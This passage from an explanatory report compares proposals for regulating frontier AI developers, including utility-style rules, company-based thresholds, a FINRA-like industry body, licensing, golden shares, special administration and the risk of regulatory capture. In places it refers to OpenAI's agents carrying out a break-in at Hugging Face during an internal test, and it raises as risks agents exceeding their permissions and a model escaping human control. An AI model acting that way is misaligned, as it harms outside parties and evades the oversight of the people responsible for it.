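Anthropic joined the stock market only on 19 November. Like OpenAI, it was unlisted when it withdrew its pledge, halted its evaluations and let METR in, so comparing the two does not show the effect of a listing. Meta, which has been listed for years, disclosed breaches during its own model tests soon after OpenAI's disclosure, according to DIGIT. On this thin evidence, unlisted developers were no less willing than a listed one to admit an embarrassing failure once a rival had done so.

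Preparing to list did lead Anthropic to disclose more. Its prospectus has about 94 pages of risks, including a warning that the company could stop knowing what is happening in parts of its own operations as Claude does more of the work. OpenAI has published technical reports on its incidents but no comparable account for investors. If OpenAI had been listed, it might also have had to disclose the September pause and its end sooner, provided they were important enough to affect its share price. Securities law would still not have required it to tell Services Australia.

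## Proposed ways of regulating frontier developers

By the summer of 2026, the heads of several leading developers were asking for a federal body to oversee them, but they disagreed about what kind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block model releases from the agency's first day. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers an industry-funded standards body that would start with voluntary testing. Academics, politicians and campaigners have based their own proposals on how railways, banks and nuclear power are regulated. The proposals differ mostly over who could stop a developer and on what grounds.

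### Treating developers as utilities

Utility-style regulation is a set of rules for essential services with weak competition. Sitaraman explains that American lawmakers once applied it to businesses such as railways, banks and grain elevators. They wanted reliable service and fair treatment of business customers as well as low prices. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They argue that the few firms controlling the lower layers can favour their own products in the layers above.

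| Tool | Effect on market power | Effect on safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing | May increase it by keeping rivals out | Direct, if the licence depends on safety |
| Equal access | Reduces it | Small, and may conflict with restricting a dangerous model |
| Separation of business lines | Reduces it | Indirect, by removing some conflicts of interest |
| Price control | Limits what a firm can gain from it | Indirect, if customers pay for safeguards |

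A licence can control who enters a market, how safely a firm operates, or both. An opinion article in Common Dreams notes that Congress required a federal licence when it opened nuclear power to private industry in 1954. A similar licence for frontier AI would let a regulator refuse unsafe developers. It would also require new companies to satisfy the regulator before earning anything, which would help established developers.

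The Hepburn Act of 1906 is an early example of separating business lines. It barred American railways from carrying most goods produced by companies they had a stake in, so a railway could not give its own coal better service than a rival's. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from the layers above it in the same way. Google could then rent out computers or sell its Gemini models, but not both. They consider separation easier to enforce than a ban on favouritism, because an inspector can easily see whether a company is in a forbidden business. Separation would do less for safety, because a cloud company with no models of its own would still want developers to keep buying computing, and Anthropic's purchase commitments would make a pause just as expensive.

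A proposed equal access rule would forbid developers that sell access to their models from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers in access, speed, price or quality. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI* recounts how Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf after reports that OpenAI might buy it. Narechania and Sitaraman note that equal access also requires some control of prices, since a developer could otherwise turn a customer away by setting a price the customer can't pay.

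Such a rule might have given a water company a way to appeal when Anthropic left it off the list for Claude Mythos Preview. But the rule must not require a developer to sell a dangerous model to everyone. The regulator would need to understand the model well enough to accept real safety reasons for refusing a customer and reject commercial reasons presented as safety.

To control prices, a regulator usually adds up a firm's costs and allows it a return on its investment. For example, a hypothetical developer with $20 billion of equipment, $10 billion of yearly costs and an allowed return of 8% could collect $11.6 billion a year from customers. If it spent another $500 million on safety tests, it could collect $12.1 billion, so its shareholders would lose nothing. This removes one reason to skimp on testing, but it also removes much of the reason to avoid waste. Hausman found that safety at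 American nuclear reactors was similar or better after they left this kind of regulation. Price control looks like the least useful of the four tools, because frontier prices are already falling and models go out of date in months.

Critics of utility-style regulation argue that AI changes too fast for it. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the products change but the structure of the industry is fairly stable, and that waiting gives the largest firms time to entrench themselves. Their reply is convincing for cloud computing, which three companies dominate, but less so for models, where the lead often changes hands. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest that competition could improve privacy and accuracy. It may reduce faults that customers notice, but Hart and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect it to protect people who aren't customers.

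### Regulating the company instead of the model

The first test in the American state laws is how much computing a developer used to train a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a test based on how much the company spends. Its sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI.

They give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly used too little computing to come under SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed that year. The amount of computing used in training is also hard to define. A developer might or might not count failed training runs, or the computing it used to generate training data, and one close to the threshold would choose the count that kept it below. A threshold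 based on dangerous abilities would be worse, because developers could avoid regulation by not looking for those abilities.

Company-wide rules could also cover dangers largely unrelated to any particular model, such as a poorly guarded algorithm, a saboteur on the staff or the quiet abolition of an internal safety committee. The regulator could require regular reports on major new abilities in anything the company is training, storing or selling, which would avoid disputes over what counts as a new model. The Hugging Face break-in supports this approach, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test, before a rule that applied only from a model's release would have taken effect.

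A company might try to avoid a spending test by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to recognize such arrangements, and that with so few frontier developers the attempt would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend much less, but argue that the frontier would still need its own rules. Open models are only months behind closed ones, so supervising just the biggest spenders may not give society much time to prepare. A spending test would at least cover some companies sooner than the $500 million revenue test in the state laws, since developers spend heavily before they earn much.

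Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks. Unlike a drug, which rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, a safe bank product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail. Supervisors therefore examine banks continuously, and embedded evaluators are the nearest equivalent in AI. The idea appeals even to some sceptics of new rules. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, for example, the data scientist Ben Lorica (2026) supports giving independent evaluators access to internal models and safety procedures.

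METR's researchers are at Anthropic by invitation, however, while a bank examiner has a legal right to enter and is backed by an agency that can order changes. A developer would find it much harder to ignore an evaluator with the same legal backing. But close supervision doesn't guarantee action. The Federal Reserve's own review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

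### An industry body modelled on FINRA

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a body for AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The stockbrokers fund FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis argues that testing must be able to adapt as models change. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

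Testing before release would still miss accidents like the Hugging Face break-in. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a body that would also test models that developers use only internally and audit them from training onwards. Membership would be compulsory. A federal agency would approve the body's rules and could write a rule itself if the body failed to produce an adequate one by a deadline.

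Thomas's best argument is that good AI engineers are paid roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. At that rate, 200 engineers would cost $200 million, less than 0.3% of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic alone has committed to pay suppliers over twelve months. A levy on companies that sell computing would raise the money, so no single developer could threaten the budget.

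The danger is that the industry would control its own regulator. To prevent this, Thomas would give independent members a majority of two or three on the board. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, so if the industry members vote together, they need only two public members to win. Thomas would also require a majority of the industry members to approve each new independent member. This should keep out people who know nothing about the business, but it could also keep out anyone the developers consider too strict.

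FINRA's record is disputed. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the campaign group Better Markets, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC's backing. They argue that an AI version without an agency and a statute would be weaker still. Thomas agrees that the full plan needs legislation, though he thinks the president could start a voluntary version now. Starting that way risks giving Congress a reason not to act.

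Self-regulation also raises a constitutional problem. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says Congress meant the SEC to stay in the background when it set up securities self-regulation in 1934. After failures by the private bodies, Congress gave the agency much more control in 1975. Courts are also pushing for more SEC control now. In one recent case, an appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private body that could block an AI model would need equally close supervision, which would bring back some of the delay that self-regulation is supposed to avoid.

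The Cato Institute would instead charter several specialist evaluators, each under an agency that already works on the subject. An evaluator for hacking might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. The government would make or review any decision to punish a developer or block a model. This solves much of the constitutional problem, but the evaluators could miss risks that belong to no existing agency, such as a model escaping human control. The Cato Institute leaves questions about such risks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

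### Competing private overseers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes letting developers choose whether to accept oversight. The government would license several private overseers, and a developer that met the standards of one would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball wants several overseers so that different methods can compete, because he thinks nobody yet knows the best way to govern frontier AI. He intends the system for the transition to advanced AI and expects something else to replace it. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a discussion of the plan on LessWrong, the government would check the overseers mainly through periodic reviews of their licences.

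Competition could also favour the most lenient overseer. Suppose one demands $100 million of safety work, another demands $20 million, and both offer the same legal protection. A developer will choose the second unless the stricter certificate is worth an extra $80 million in sales or reputation. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and the government could withdraw the lenient overseer's licence, but it would have to recognise the leniency before an accident exposed it. In Gujarat, where factories chose their auditors, the regulator could similarly withdraw auditors' certificates and still received many false reports.

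Ball's bargain makes the most sense for disasters too large for a developer to pay for. Liability is a weak deterrent in those cases, so the public gives up little by waiving it and may gain an overseer's scrutiny. For smaller harms, which a developer could afford to compensate, waiving liability would remove a deterrent that probably works.

### Stronger public powers

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan in October. *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI* (Krishnan, 2026) says it combines enforceable federal safety standards, continuous independent testing and strict accountability. Cantwell also wants federal agencies and the national laboratories to lead the testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. The laboratories employ experts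 on nuclear and biological weapons, who can work with secrets that a private tester could not see.

The main doubt is whether government has the capacity to oversee developers. In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier warns that only people with access to enough computing power can do the research needed to hold developers to account. A law could partly address this by requiring developers to provide the computing power, but hiring enough experts would be harder.

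The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would rely on federally licensed private verifiers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day. A violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, compared with $1 million under California's law. Anthropic would still earn $365 million in three days. The bill requires each very large developer to retain a verifier. If that means choosing and paying one, the licensing agency would have to recheck the verifiers' work to make up for their lack of independence.

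Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, wants mandatory testing, independent supervision and the break-up of the AI giants. She argues that America has regulated dangerous technologies before, and that self-regulation mainly serves to keep the government away. She cites Meta, which launched its own oversight measures around 2018. She writes that jury trials later revealed that the company had concealed evidence of serious harm to children.

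Khan argues for breaking up companies that control a critical technology, its inputs and its distribution, because they have conflicts of interest. More independent companies might race each other harder, but developers are already racing hard. The bigger limitation is that a break-up would mostly affect firms such as Google, which own many layers of the business, and would leave OpenAI and Anthropic in charge of their own models.

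The Common Dreams article appeared in October, before Anthropic listed. It called on Congress to ban frontier developers from listing on the stock market until it had created a federal licence, and then to let only licensed developers list. The licence would require independent evaluation before release, along with insurance and compensation funds. Congress has previously required railways and electric utilities to get approval before issuing shares. The article's main argument is that once millions of households own the shares through pension funds, they will form a powerful lobby against any slowdown.

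Anthropic's listing has made this plan out of date for that company, but not for OpenAI. Delaying a listing would not stop a developer from training models with private money, and it would delay the disclosures that come with a prospectus. The most useful part of the proposal is the licence's power to pause training or release, which no purchase contract could override and which does not depend on a listing. A law that suspended a developer's fixed payments for computing during an ordered pause would remove one of the strongest reasons to resist the pause, though suppliers would presumably charge more in return.

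### Public ownership and veto shares

Mother Jones' *What AI regulation and ownership could be* (2026) reports that both Sam Altman and Senator Bernie Sanders have suggested some form of public ownership of AI. B Cavello of the Aspen Institute, whom the magazine interviewed, prefers "public AI", meaning open models and tools that communities can adapt. Public AI would offer people an alternative to the big developers, but it would not give anyone power over those developers.

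Kalash, in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, favours small state holdings in a separate fund with limited voting rights, which would give the public a share of the profits and the companies some legitimacy. Kalash recognises that a government that is shareholder, customer and regulator at once may protect the company from rules. Konisky and Teodoro's finding that regulators punish public facilities less often than private ones suggests that this fear is justified. Keeping the fund separate from the regulator would help, but a fund with few votes could not make a developer safer.

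A veto share, or golden share, would let a government block certain decisions without owning much of the company. Thames Water's creditors have offered one to the British government, and the American government obtained one in US Steel in 2025. Detailed proposals for one in a frontier developer are hard to find. It could sensibly cover rare decisions, such as a sale to a foreign buyer, the removal of a public benefit purpose or the abolition of Anthropic's Trust. It would suit model releases badly, because they are frequent and technical. A minister using the veto also might not have to give reasons or face an appeal, whereas a licensing agency normally would.

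### If a developer ran out of money

In an interview with Hendrix (2026) in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, Asad Ramzanali contrasts J.P. Morgan's forecast of $5 trillion of AI investment by 2030 with revenues of tens of billions. He considers a crash plausible but not certain. Revenue has grown quickly since he spoke in April, but OpenAI is reportedly still making large losses.

Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* summarises Ramzanali's plan for after a crash. The plan includes turning stranded data centres into a public cloud and introducing a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. These measures would reshape the industry, but somebody would still have to look after the failed company's models in the meantime.

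American bankruptcy law would handle part of this reasonably well. A company can keep operating while it restructures, and it can cancel contracts it cannot afford, leaving the suppliers with claims for damages. A bankrupt developer might stop training new models and still sell its existing ones. Customers could also switch to a rival, so keeping the service running matters less than it does for a water company.

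The safety argument for a special procedure is stronger. A bankruptcy court mainly protects creditors' interests, and the model weights would be among the developer's most valuable assets. The highest bidder might have poor safeguards. Security staff might leave during a long sale, leaving nobody to watch for misuse or for agents exceeding their permissions. The government can block a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but it has no comparable power over a careless American buyer.

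A version of special administration could put guarding the weights and monitoring running systems ahead of repaying creditors. Large American banks already have to write plans for their orderly failure, and a developer's plan could name who would guard its weights, which essential services use its models and how to shut those models down. Thames Water's experience suggests that insolvency should not be the only trigger for special administration, since lenders can postpone it for years. The administrator would also need money immediately. Kalash opposes taxpayer bailouts of unprofitable AI companies, and a fund that developers paid into in advance would avoid the need for a bailout.

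### Whether the industry would capture its regulator

In 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies might capture policy. Fifteen discussed companies setting the agenda, 13 discussed advocacy and 10 discussed their influence over academics. Most worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. These are informed opinions about what could happen, not measurements of capture.

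CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares laws and bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. This is consistent with regulatory capture, but it would also happen if cautious lawmakers preferred rules they knew companies could follow. Such caution is a less convincing explanation for the deep cuts that California and New York made to their maximum fines.

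Anthropic privately shared a draft bill with lawmakers, and it later leaked. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let companies pay their own evaluators. It also set such a strict standard for blocking a dangerous model that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it. The draft went further than the company's public position, which suggests that a developer's public statements are a poor guide to what it asks for in private. The draft shows that Anthropic tried to influence lawmakers, but not that it succeeded.

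Developers also disagree about whether there should be a national AI regulator. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that the idea was flawed, while Hassabis, Altman and Musk have all spoken favorably of it. Thomas counts on rivalry between developers, since each will want the regulator to scrutinize the others. This rivalry should help with rules that hurt one company more than its rivals, but it will not help with the size of fines, which all of them would like to keep small.

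Sitaraman notes that people accuse utility law of capture because businesses can benefit from it, although regulation often aims to help an industry grow. A developer's support for a rule therefore doesn't prove that the rule is bad. A regulator's decisions are better evidence of capture, especially whether it rules against large developers when the ruling would cost them a lot. No American regulator has had the power to do that on safety grounds. Refusing to create one for fear of capture would give developers most of the benefits they could get from a captured regulator.

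### Whether a government would misuse the power

Thomas writes that since the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Any agency that could block a model would therefore answer to the president. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing model releases based on unspecified criteria. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a security risk after the company refused to drop limits on military use.

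Licensing could make this sort of pressure easier to apply and harder to see. An official who wanted a favour could put a company's lead at risk by taking a few extra weeks over its next application, without having to declare the company a threat. The Common Dreams article supports licensing but warns that no administration should use the system to extract favours, including unrestricted military access to models.

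One answer is that a hostile government already has plenty of power, as the June export controls showed. A statute could replace vague powers with published criteria, deadlines, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court. This would work only if the statute also limited the existing powers. Otherwise, a president who lost a dispute over a licence could still use export controls, and the statute would only have added to the president's powers.

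Thomas relies instead on the private body's board, whose members only the board itself could remove. According to the Cato Institute, courts require more government supervision the more power a private body has to compel companies. The supervisor would answer to the president, which weakens this defence. Thomas would restrict the subjects on which the supervisor could rewrite rules, and let courts review disputes. Those limits might stop a president from adding unreasonable demands, but they would do less to stop a friendly supervisor from overturning penalties on a favoured company.

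Giving state officials a role in oversight spreads the power more widely. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive incident reports and enforce penalties, so a president could not protect a company simply by telling federal officials to do nothing. However, more officials, some of them running for office, could then harass a company they disliked.

Protecting a regulator from politicians can also make capture easier, because fewer powerful outsiders are watching it. A regulator that answers closely to elected officials is more open to political interference. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons and letting courts review its decisions help against both dangers, but they slow decisions down, and some facts about hacking or biological weapons will have to stay secret.

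### Relying on existing law and competition

Some people would rather not create a new regulator. Lorica's default is to govern AI within each industry under existing laws, so the regulators who already oversee hospitals or banks would handle AI there. This avoids a single agency that companies could capture or a president could misuse. Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, argues that regulating the uses of AI is broadly feasible, but that verifying what developers are doing at the global frontier is much harder.

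Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that some of the worst risks arise during training and that users can't detect them. They add that rules on uses can be a heavier burden than rules on developers. On their reading, a 2025 Texas bill could have required a company to write a formal impact assessment because it used a language model to help draft a job advertisement.

Khan agrees with the sceptics that companies are already subject to the law, including negligence, product liability and consumer protection law. Executives can also be personally liable. She would start enforcing these laws now and also pass new ones. Existing law may be enough for everyday harms, which victims can trace and companies can pay for, but it can be very slow. Ellen Goodman of Rutgers Law School told Broadband Breakfast's panel that social media had gone three decades without a legal framework, leaving liability law to deal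 with it, most recently in Meta's settlement with the states.

Rob Bonta's suit over the Hugging Face break-in may show how far existing law reaches. He brought it about four months after the break-in, which is fast compared with lawsuits over social media but still too late to prevent the harm. If he wins, a court will have held a developer responsible for what its systems did during an internal test, before any customer had used them.
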